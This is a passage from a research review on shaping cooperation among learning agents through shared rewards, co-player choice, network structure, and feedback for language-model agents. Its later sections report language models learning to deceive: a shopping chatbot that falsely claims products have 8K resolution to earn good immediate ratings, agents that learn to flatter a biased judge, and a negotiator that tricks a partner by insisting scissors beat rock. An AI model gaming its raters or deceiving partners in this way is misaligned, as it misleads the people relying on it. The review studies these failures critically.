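| 74% | +0.04 | about 77,000 |
| 70% | +0.2 | 2,900 |
| 50% | +1 | 100 |

Willis and colleagues estimated s* by experiment, so their estimates reflect both the incentive and how well the agents could detect it. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. They first trained selfish agents with PPO, then lowered s in stages until the group's total reward was close to the highest it reached.

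In Commons Harvest with seven agents, s* was between 0.29 and 0.33. The group collected an average of 295 apples at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, while the standard deviation across the five training runs fell from 171 to 45. The runs therefore ended with more similar totals, but the researchers didn't measure whether each agent's return became less noisy.

In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the researchers estimated s* to be between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain, because the finding that agents did worse at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. They used a threshold of 0.1, but with the more usual 0.05 the estimate would have been between 0.29 and 0.33, as in Commons Harvest. In one recorded run, an agent that had cleaned only some of the time began cleaning full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the apples other agents picked.

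The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating either kind makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore earns more in the long run by eating green mushrooms.

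Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time discovered the incentive to eat green mushrooms, but agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't and ate almost only red ones. Sharing rewards didn't help, because the incentive already existed but was hard to detect.

Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up without this gradual build-up. Groups did slightly better at the self-interest level than with a full team reward, and they suggest this is because credit is easier to assign when an agent's own reward counts for more. Groups that shared slightly too little also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, as expected if the incentive was positive but small.

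### Incentives that survive rescaling

A payment of fixed size may stop working when other rewards change. If all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma become ten times larger, a bonus that used to outweigh the gain from defecting now offsets only about a tenth of it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards.

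When agent i does at least as well as it expected, it sends its current reward uᵢ to its neighbours. Each neighbour j replies with the difference ūⱼ − uᵢ, where ūⱼ is its own recent average reward. Agent i adds this difference to its reward, and agent j subtracts it. If there are several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

Suppose a defector in Baumann's game keeps earning 4 from a cooperator whose average reward has dropped to 0. The difference is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, earning 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 1 against a defector. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the differences by ten, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them, so cooperation remains the better choice.

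The swap is complete only if the exploitation continues. If two agents have always cooperated, the victim of a first defection still has an average of about 3, so the difference is about −1. The defector ends up with roughly 3, the same as for cooperating, so it gains nothing and loses almost nothing by defecting.

DRIVE can also penalise agents that have done nothing wrong. If only agent i sends a message, its adjusted reward is uᵢ + (ūⱼ − uᵢ) = ūⱼ, so its own reward cancels out. Like a cheat, an agent that earns more than its neighbour through skill or luck loses its advantage.

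Altmann and colleagues ran DRIVE 20 times in each of four games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and with four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. When rewards grew steadily, grew in steps or decayed, cooperation remained about as high as with constant rewards. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped whenever they came close to zero, and then recovered. MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange fixed-value tokens, did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games with constant rewards, but cooperation under MATE declined in all but one of the tests with changing rewards. The researchers reported measures of cooperation with confidence intervals, but not the variance of returns.

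### The smallest sufficient ethical reward

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest added reward that makes agents behave ethically. Each agent has an individual reward R₀ and an ethical reward Rₑ, and the environment gives the agent R₀ + wRₑ. The designer has to find the weight w.

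The method first trains benchmark agents that always put the ethical reward before the individual one. It then searches for the weight w between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the interval. If agents trained at w = 5 come close enough to the benchmark agents' ethical return, the next test uses a lower weight; otherwise, it uses a higher one. After six such training runs, the remaining interval is less than 0.2 wide.

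The test game has five agents that each need 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to gather an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. Agents can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. Donating a surplus apple lowers the individual reward by 1 and raises the ethical reward by 0.7, so the weight on the ethical reward must exceed about 1.43 for a donation to increase the combined reward, even ignoring the time it takes. The search found a weight of 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and 1.72 for a group with four.

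New agents then learned separately in the finished environments. All five survived in 100% of episodes in the first group and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% when the ethical reward had no weight. Weights of 5 or more reduced the individual rewards and hardly improved the ethical ones. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues measured survival, average returns and how much those returns varied between episodes, but didn't test whether the added reward reduced that variation or made learning less noisy.

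The environment is meant to work for any learning algorithm, but its final version was tested with only one. A weight that is barely large enough for one algorithm may be too small for another that handles noise less well. Similarly, agents that share only slightly more than the minimum may fail to detect the gain from cooperating.

### Who pays

In a simulation, an added reward costs nothing. Elsewhere, it has to come from somewhere.

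| Method | Source of the added reward |
|---|---|
| Planning agent | An outside budget, or fines on the other learner |
| Meta-gradient design | An outside budget, or taxes on the agents |
| Reward exchange | The other agents, under a fixed agreement |
| DRIVE | The other agents, according to reward differences |
| Ethical embedding | The designer of the environment |

Baumann's planner learned to reward cooperation while it was rare and to penalise defection once cooperation was common. After the switch it seldom had to intervene, and the total of its rewards and penalties fell towards zero. In the foraging game, the reward for punishers also came from outside the group, but the environment had to keep supplying it for every justified punishment.

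The planner doesn't always need an outside budget. When Baumann restricted the planner to moving rewards between the two learners, mutual cooperation was still 98.9% in Chicken and 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stag Hunt it averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3%, consistent with seven runs succeeding and three failing. Transfers work poorly there because the planner needs to make mutual defection less attractive, and it can't do that by taking from one defector to pay the other.

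Reward exchange and DRIVE need no outside source of reward, but they need agents to take part. An agent that kept its whole reward while the others shared theirs would earn more than they do, so joining the exchange can itself be a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues avoid this by assuming a binding contract. DRIVE relies on truthful messages, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalise innocent agents. If every agent ignores the protocol, they play the original game.

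### Whether the designer knows the right outcome

Baumann's planner maximises total reward, regardless of who gets it. In the ethical gathering game, the designer decided in advance that donating was good and how many points to award for it. Agents sometimes met the standard but left the weakest agent worse off than under the benchmark policy. In the group with four efficient agents, the inefficient one survived almost every time, but its individual return was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the benchmark.

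Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, try to learn the reward instead of writing it by hand. They recorded 500 episodes of a small harvesting game in which two agents moved at random, and removed some of the apples halfway through. They then ranked the episodes by how well the group withstood the loss, using a score that combined consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time agents went without food. Finally, they used an algorithm to infer a reward that favours the higher-ranked episodes.

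Agents that received both this reward and their ordinary one ate the last apple in 13.2% of test episodes, far less often than agents with the ordinary reward alone, and ate more in total. In a larger game with four agents, the last apple disappeared in 6 of 50 episodes instead of 25. These results measure cooperation and survival, not variance.

The designer's judgement still matters, because somebody has to choose what the score includes. The most successful version also used features the researchers designed by hand, such as the number of apples near each agent. Some other learned rewards produced agents that scored well on resilience by hardly eating anything. The researchers noticed this because they also checked how much the agents ate, and they chose a different reward.

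### Exploiting the added reward

Algorithms that design incentives can also score well on their targets in unintended ways. Yang and colleagues applied their algorithm to a simulated economy in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade and build houses. The algorithm set the tax rates for seven income brackets and tried to maximise productivity multiplied by equality.

Early in one run, the algorithm taxed the most skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were nearly equal. This raised the score immediately, because the agents hadn't yet learned that work no longer paid. Once they learned this, productivity collapsed. The algorithm accounts for the effect of incentives after only one update of the agents' policies, so it couldn't predict a decline that took thousands of episodes. It later lowered the taxes on skilled agents, and productivity recovered.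 Without such a long period of trial and error, a designer could easily have mistaken the early peak for success.

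## Choosing co-players and the order of training games

A designer can choose whom a learner plays against and the order in which it plays different games without changing the payoffs. These choices matter because many of the consequences of helping or cheating come from how other agents respond.

### Adding tit-for-tat players

In *Learning through probing*, Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) tested a simple change of co-players. Two Q-learning agents played 20-round matches of a prisoner's dilemma and could see the last four rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. When the two agents played only each other, they learned to defect. The researchers then added players that always followed tit-for-tat, and matched everyone at random.

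The learners earned much more with one tit-for-tat player. With two, they learned to cooperate consistently, even with each other. Their rewards reached the maximum for mutual cooperation and varied less. The results are in graphs, without exact figures. Rewards vary less once everyone behaves alike, so the drop in variation doesn't show that the learning signal became less noisy.

Anastassacos and Musolesi attribute the result to how quickly tit-for-tat punishes defection. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating gives up at most 2 points in the current round and gains at least 3 in the next. A co-player that is still learning responds much more slowly. Early in training it moves at random, so its next move doesn't depend on what the agent just did, and cooperating only loses points. It may learn to stop cooperating with an exploiter, but only after many updates, when the exploiter can no longer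 tell which of its moves caused the change. Tit-for-tat also responds the same way every time, so its responses add no noise.

The added players also change the incentive. The table shows a learner's average gain per match from always cooperating instead of always defecting.

| Tit-for-tat players | Share of matches against them | Gain if the other learner always defects | Gain if the other learner always cooperates |
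|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| 1 | 1/2 | +8 | −2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | +17 | +11 |

When the co-players are one tit-for-tat player and one that always cooperates, a learner still gains slightly by exploiting the one that always cooperates. With a second tit-for-tat player, the learner does better by cooperating with both kinds of co-player. The calculation leaves out strategies that respond to the co-player, but it suggests that adding the second tit-for-tat player changed the learner's incentive and didn't only make an existing one clearer.

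Other fixed players worked less well. "Sneaky" defects after three cooperative moves in a row. When it was present, one learner cooperated somewhat and earned almost nothing, while the other mostly defected. "Punisher" retaliates immediately, for a time that depends on how often its opponent has defected. The learners could see only four rounds, so they may not have been able to tell why a punishment was continuing.

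### Agents that account for their co-players' learning

The alternative is to change the agent so that it anticipates how others will learn. This can help when no agent learns to cooperate because the others haven't. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of learner. A naive learner updates its policy after each game, using only the rewards from that game. A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games and updates only at the end, so it can observe how its behaviour changed the naive learner.

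Naive learners don't learn from single games, however. They average over a batch of B noisy games played in parallel. A single move therefore shifts the naive learner's update by only about 1/B, but the update then changes its behaviour in all B of the next games. The algorithm, COALA-PG, accounts for this by giving each action in game b the credit

(1/B) × [rewards in the rest of game b + rewards in all B games of every later round of play]

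It multiplies this credit by ∇ log π, as in an ordinary policy gradient, and sums the results over all actions in all the parallel games.

Suppose B is 100, and a concession loses the agent 2 points now but makes the naive learner slightly more cooperative, which gains the agent 0.05 points in each of the next 100 games. The total gain is 5 points, which exceeds the loss of 2, so the concession is worthwhile. An agent that followed only its own game would see the same loss but a gain of only 0.05.

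COALA-PG's estimate is correct on average, and unlike LOLA it doesn't need access to the co-player's parameters. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with a version of the credit rule that ignored the other parallel games, the whole group ended up defecting. The group also defected under M-FOS, an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current game.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

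Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners learn extortion, which means making cooperation the co-player's best option while keeping most of the benefit. In the game that Meulemans and colleagues used, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. Suppose an extortioner cooperates three-quarters of the time after the co-player cooperates, and never after the co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates earns 0.5 per round, while the extortioner earns 1.25. A co-player that always defects earns almost nothing, so it does better to cooperate.

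When two extortioners meet, each faces an opponent that rewards cooperation. Each can therefore earn more by cooperating more often, and learning moves both towards full cooperation.

Groups that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, even if everyone began by always defecting, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Learning-aware agents don't update during a series of games, so in a group without naive learners, an agent gets no evidence that its behaviour can make others more cooperative.

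The same reasoning explains a puzzling result with LOLA, in which each agent simulates how its co-player will learn. LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated only a few of the co-player's updates, but when they simulated many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. After a few updates, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, which is itself an extortioner, but after many it becomes a naive learner that is easy to exploit.

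Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Clean Up in which agents can briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often. These results come from five runs.

### A varied pool of opponents

Ordinary learning algorithms can produce a similar result if the designer chooses the opponents well. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks that remember all earlier rounds of a 100-round match. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous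 round. The agents received no label identifying which kind of opponent they faced.

Unlike tit-for-tat players, most of these fixed opponents don't reward cooperation. With the payoffs used here, which were the same as in the extortion example, constant cooperation would be the best response to only about one in eight random opponents if they responded only to the agent's last move. An agent earns more in this pool if it works out during the match what its opponent is like and adjusts. The network's weights don't change during a match, so the agent adapts only through its memory.

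An agent that adapts like this resembles a naive learner, except that it changes within a match rather than over many updates. It can therefore fall victim to extortion too. Weis and colleagues tested the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against fixed opponents only. It learned to find a good response to each within a match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion.
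3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, within matches and over the course of training.

With the full pool, agents learned to cooperate under both algorithms tested, A2C (a standard actor-critic method) and PPI (a new method that plans using a learned model of the game). When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, agents learned to defect under both. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the games used to pre-train the model, so that comparison changes two things at once. The A2C result is clearer evidence of the opponents' effect because A2C had no such pre-training.

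Agents also learned to defect when training still included the fixed opponents but they received each opponent's identity at the start of the match. An agent that recognises another learner can use a separate policy against it and doesn't need to adapt during the match. The other learner then gains nothing by trying to influence that agent.

The fixed opponents thus make the learners responsive to one another, which indirectly creates an incentive to cooperate. They also shorten the delay, because a learner now responds to cooperation within the same match.

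### Who meets whom

A designer can also decide which agents meet. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 Q-learning agents on networks where each played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and could see their last move. In randomly linked networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

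Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy several times in a row. They compare this to lowering the discount factor, because an agent has less reason to cooperate if the next opponent may not reciprocate.

How the links are arranged also matters. In another set of networks, agents still had four neighbours on average, but the researchers redirected some links to distant agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths, but redirecting links also breaks up tight clusters, so path length may not be the cause.

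Allowing agents to choose their partners helped them cooperate, even when anyone could play with anyone. But when agents could see a partner's identity and only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. When they could see the last five or ten moves instead, mutual cooperation rose above 50% and was no longer significantly different from that in groups where agents couldn't see identities.

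Identifying partners individually may make learning harder for cooperators. A defector only has to learn how to treat the partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. An agent that learns separately about 31 possible partners gets, on average, only 1/31 of its experience from each. An agent that responds to its partners' past behaviour instead can apply what it learned from one partner to all the others.

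### Differences between partners as a signal

Partner choice gives agents a reason to cooperate only if potential partners differ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a rule called "out-for-tat", under which two partners stay together only if both cooperated. Each episode has two rounds, and each agent's probability of cooperating stays fixed throughout the episode. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b.

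An agent that defects always gets a new partner. An agent that cooperates keeps any partner that has just cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. After defecting, an agent's next partner cooperates 50% of the time, but after cooperating, this rises to 66%. The difference of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Over the two rounds, the incentive to cooperate is

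b × Var − 2c

In this example, cooperation therefore increases on average if b is more than 12.5 times c. The variance can't exceed 0.25, so b must always be more than eight times c. (The paper gives a minimum of four, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The condition is less strict in longer episodes. If partners always stay together or always separate, the population learns to defect. Staying together doesn't help because agents in this model can't retaliate.

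Variation between co-players usually adds noise, but here it creates the difference in return that a learner needs. Noise in learning can also produce this variation. In one simulation, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the formula required a variance of 0.067. The population's initial variance was only 0.05, but groups of cooperators and defectors still formed. When everyone started with a 50% chance of cooperating, a higher learning rate helped a group of cooperators to form, because random errors in the updates made the agents' policies diverge. Noisier updates therefore helped cooperation in Russell and colleagues' simulations, as small batches did in the Stag Hunt.

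### Position in a network

Networks also affect which way of sharing payoffs works. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) kept the links fixed and varied how agents shared common resources. Each of 50 agents belonged to its own pool and its neighbours' pools. Contributions grew by half, up to a limit, before a planner divided them among the pool's members. The agents tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs rather than learn by reinforcement.

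Under equal sharing, an agent in a pool of five got back only 0.3 of each unit it contributed, and cooperation collapsed. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50%, but agents without enough resources to contribute received nothing and could never recover.

A planner trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 100% within 200 steps on networks with a few highly connected agents. Oin and colleagues then approximated its policy with a simple rule. In pools centred on poorly connected agents, the rule sometimes let those agents keep more. It mostly rewarded contributions in pools around agents with a medium number of links, and shared more equally in pools around highly connected agents when resources were plentiful. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, the rule was more reliable than the planner.

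The planner had a credit assignment problem of its own, since a bad early decision could ruin cooperation for the rest of an episode. It failed in all eight training runs when it had no examples from simpler sharing rules to imitate, but succeeded in seven when it did.

### A curriculum that reduced payoffs

The order of training can help agents find an incentive. In the mushroom game described earlier, agents discovered the benefit of green mushrooms only when companions joined one at a time. But early experience can also mislead agents, as Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*.

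The final task was a ten-round public goods game for four language models. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. They could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target. Some groups first played a sequence of shorter games: a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' next prompts.

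| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff | Difference from no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All the shorter games, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All the shorter games, from simple to complex | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Same as above, but with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

Defecting is often the rational choice in very short games, and the lessons reflected this. One lesson was that players should defect from the first round. Agents then applied this advice to the longer game, where punishment gave them more reason to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum.

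The last row shows that the harm came from the written lessons, which turned results from three-round games into general advice, and not from the games themselves. Agents that played the same sequence but received only generic advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned more than agents with no preparation. Learned pessimism appeared in less than 5% of their reasoning. The researchers didn't test lessons written by people or a curriculum that began with games that reward cooperation.

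Pessimism about contributing doesn't fully explain the low scores either. If nobody contributed or punished, every player would finish with 200 tokens. Agents in the full curriculum averaged 153.6, so they must have lost at least 46 tokens each, on average, through punishment.

### One word of communication

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication, starting with a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four players hunted the stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters earned nothing and hare hunters earned 3. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will too. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to join.

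Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each player could send one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. Most messages in successful rounds were "stag". The messages didn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to a choice, so they worked by helping players predict one another.

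Communication was less useful in the public goods game with punishment. It raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens available, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Under the rules of the ten-round game, this implies losses from punishment rose from about 73 to about 158 tokens per player. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

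In another version, the common fund quadrupled, and agents that could communicate contributed everything. But with four players, each contributed token returns exactly one token to the contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. These experiments suggest that brief messages can help agents coordinate when their incentives already align, but not that messages remove an incentive to cheat.

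### Removing the designed co-players

Whether cooperation survives without the designed co-players depends on what the learners picked up from them. Anastassacos and Musolesi didn't test what happens when the tit-for-tat players leave. Always cooperating is close to the best response to tit-for-tat, so a learner surrounded by such players has little incentive to learn to retaliate. Two learners that always cooperate earn 60 points each per match, but either could earn 100 by defecting throughout while the other cooperates. If they kept exploring and learning after the tit-for-tat players left, they would probably discover that defecting earns more.

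Something similar happened in the partner-choice experiment by Son and colleagues. When agents could see five or ten past moves, cooperation rose at first, but defectors then singled out agents that cooperated unconditionally, and mutual defection spread. Cooperation recovered only as more agents learned to retaliate.

Agents that have learned to influence their co-players may do better. The third stage of the experiment by Weis and colleagues is close to a removal test, because the two extortioners then trained only against each other. PPI agents moved towards cooperation. A2C agents did so at first, but some of the five runs later collapsed into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Meulemans and colleagues also found that two agents became cooperative together after learning to extort naive learners. Easily influenced co-players may therefore be necessary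 to start cooperation but not always to maintain it.

A more direct test would remove the fixed opponents from the mixed pool once the agents were cooperating, then continue training for a long time. Without varied opponents, agents would have less reason to keep adapting within a match. They might slowly lose the ability to respond to a defector, and then they would no longer have a reason to cooperate with each other.

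## Feedback on conversations for language-model agents

Most of the learners described so far choose among a few moves and get a reward after each one. Language-model agents bargain, persuade and give advice in free text, and often receive a single score for a whole conversation. In SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for such conversations, two language models play characters with private goals. A third model then reads the transcript and scores each character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal.

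Such a score gives equal credit to everything a character said, as a single reward at the end of an answer does under GRPO. The partner's replies also add noise. Suppose an agent speaks ten times, each utterance is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one raises the final score by 0.5. When the agent evaluates one utterance, the other nine add a variance of about 0.56 to the score. If the partner's replies add a variance of 1, the agent needs 50 conversations with a good utterance at that point and 50 with a bad one to meet the two-standard-error rule. It can't just collect those trials, because the same utterance rarely recurs in the same context.

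The judge also sees only the transcript. If a seller closes a deal with a false claim, the seller's score goes up, because the buyer finds out only after the conversation ends.

### Credit for single utterances

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, replace the single score with a separate reward for each utterance. They first had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios. Once a conversation was over, GPT-4o reread all of it and rated how much each utterance had contributed. The reward for utterance aₜ in conversation τ is

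rₜ = G × A(aₜ, τ)

where G is the score for the whole conversation and A is the contribution, between 0 and 1. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation scored 8 gets a reward of 4.

SOTOPIA's judge scores seven dimensions. Goal achievement, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10, while relationships and financial benefit run from −5 to 5. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so an agent can only lose points on them. The final method rescales each of the utterance rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge to between 0 and 1, then averages the three. The published formula doesn't specify whether the rescaling uses the lowest and highest values in one conversation or in the whole data set. If it uses those from one conversation, the size of G would cancel out, and an utterance would get the same reward whether the conversation succeeded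 or failed.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict these rewards by minimising the squared error. This reward model's input ends with the utterance being scored, so it learns roughly the average reward for similar utterances in similar situations. They first trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then trained it with GRPO, using the reward model to score 16 candidate utterances at the same point in a conversation. The partner's later replies don't affect these scores, so they add no noise to the comparison, but the reward model's own errors do affect it.

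With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained model reached a goal score of 7.17 on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the same role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an earlier training method did slightly better than both on the full set, at 8.42 and 8.41. The trained model's lead over GPT-4o on the hard set is also small. It scored 7.39 on that set in another of the paper's tests, which appears to use the same set-up, so its score varied between tests by as much as the lead.

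The next table shows what each part of the method contributed on the hard scenarios. The partner was a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the conversation's full score | 5.61 |
| One chosen utterance gets the full score | 6.64 |
| Utterances divide the score between them | 6.74 |
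| Each utterance rated separately, goal only | 7.21 |
| Each utterance rated separately, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Each utterance rated separately, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Reinforcement learning that gave every utterance in a conversation the same score produced a worse model than imitation alone. A reward model trained on such scores probably learns to predict how the conversation is going, which barely helps it tell candidate utterances apart. The utterances also had to be rated after the conversation. When GPT-4o rated each one without seeing what came next, the goal score was 6.69, no better than with imitation.

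The benefit of combining dimensions is less certain. Doubling the weight on the goal lowered the goal score to 7.05, below the 7.21 from rewarding the goal alone, and adding believability lowered it to 6.30. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or the results vary a lot between training runs.

### Whether a judge removes noise or adds bias

A judge can make random errors, which differ from one rating to the next, and systematic ones, which favour certain behaviour. In the variance identity, random errors add to the noise variance, and averaging over more ratings reduces their effect. A systematic error that depends on the agent's action changes the signal itself. (A judge that is equally generous to everyone does no harm, because the baseline subtracts the generosity.)

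Suppose an honest answer is worth 1 point more than a flattering one, but the judge overrates flattery by 1.5 points. The agent then learns to flatter, and halving the size of the judge's random errors lets it learn this in a quarter as many trials.

Yu and colleagues asked people to score 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced them. SOTOPIA-π in the table is an earlier method that combines imitation with learning from the model's own best conversations.

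| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Utterance rewards, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Utterance rewards, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o, but their scores showed half the total improvement (0.48 against 0.97). Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points and the human ratings by 0.09, a gain small enough that it could easily be chance.

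The model's behaviour also changed in ways the goal score doesn't measure. Its average utterance grew to 77 words, compared with 37 for the model trained only by imitation. Yu and colleagues regard this as richer conversation, but GPT-4o may rate longer answers higher, which they didn't test. The trained model also gave away more secrets, and its score for keeping them fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set. This isn't surprising, since its training reward didn't include keeping secrets.

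Yu and colleagues argue that the model didn't just learn to score well with one judge, because its goal scores improved with five different judges and five different partners. But all five judges were language models and could share a bias. The ratings of single utterances are better evidence, since GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four human annotators, whose ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with one another. The judge's ratings evidently reflect much of what people see in a conversation and make credit assignment far less noisy, though the judge also seems to have exaggerated the improvement.

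### Rating advice after its consequences

An agent can also mislead an unbiased judge. When people rate an adviser right after a conversation, they rate the outcome they expect, and the adviser has just shaped that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on such ratings can teach a model to deceive. It proposes hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

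In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. If the product has the feature, the utility is the lowest price among products with that feature divided by the price paid.

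A larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and compared pairs of conversations. In the ordinary version, it judged them immediately. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. In one case, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly replied that none did.

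Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the chatbots. Each person gave one rating before learning the outcome and one after. Buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

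Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, with a tiny preference for the deceptive one. Given how much these ratings varied, detecting the difference under the two-standard-error rule would take about 3,200 ratings of each chatbot, and the result would wrongly favor the deceptive one. With ratings given after the outcome, about 13 of each are enough to show that the honest chatbot is better. These later ratings varied more, but the difference between the chatbots was about 20 times larger.

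Hindsight simulation deals with delay by simulating the consequence before the rating. Training doesn't have to wait for someone to be disappointed by a real purchase, discounting doesn't shrink the loss, and no unrelated events intervene. The method also changes the chatbot's incentive, because a false promise that used to raise its reward now lowers it.

Even an imperfect simulator can keep the chatbot from improving the simulated outcome by exaggerating, because it predicts what the product will be like without using the chatbot's claims. But if the simulator always leaves out some kind of harm, the chatbot won't learn to avoid it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects that unfold over many stages. A purchase is easy to simulate because the product either has the feature or doesn't. The aftermath of a broken promise is harder, because the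 simulator would have to predict how other people respond, and those responses cause much of the noise in social feedback.

### Negotiators with conflicting interests

Better feedback about an agent's own reward doesn't make the agent cooperative if it gains by exploiting its partner. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied this in three two-player games scored by fixed rules rather than a judge. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

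The third game, Trust-and-Split, involves conversation. In each of ten rounds, both players get a secret rock, paper or scissors hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Honest players who leave all the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

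Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully and then claimed every coin. Another model, trained against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, learned to insist that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this and gave up coins.

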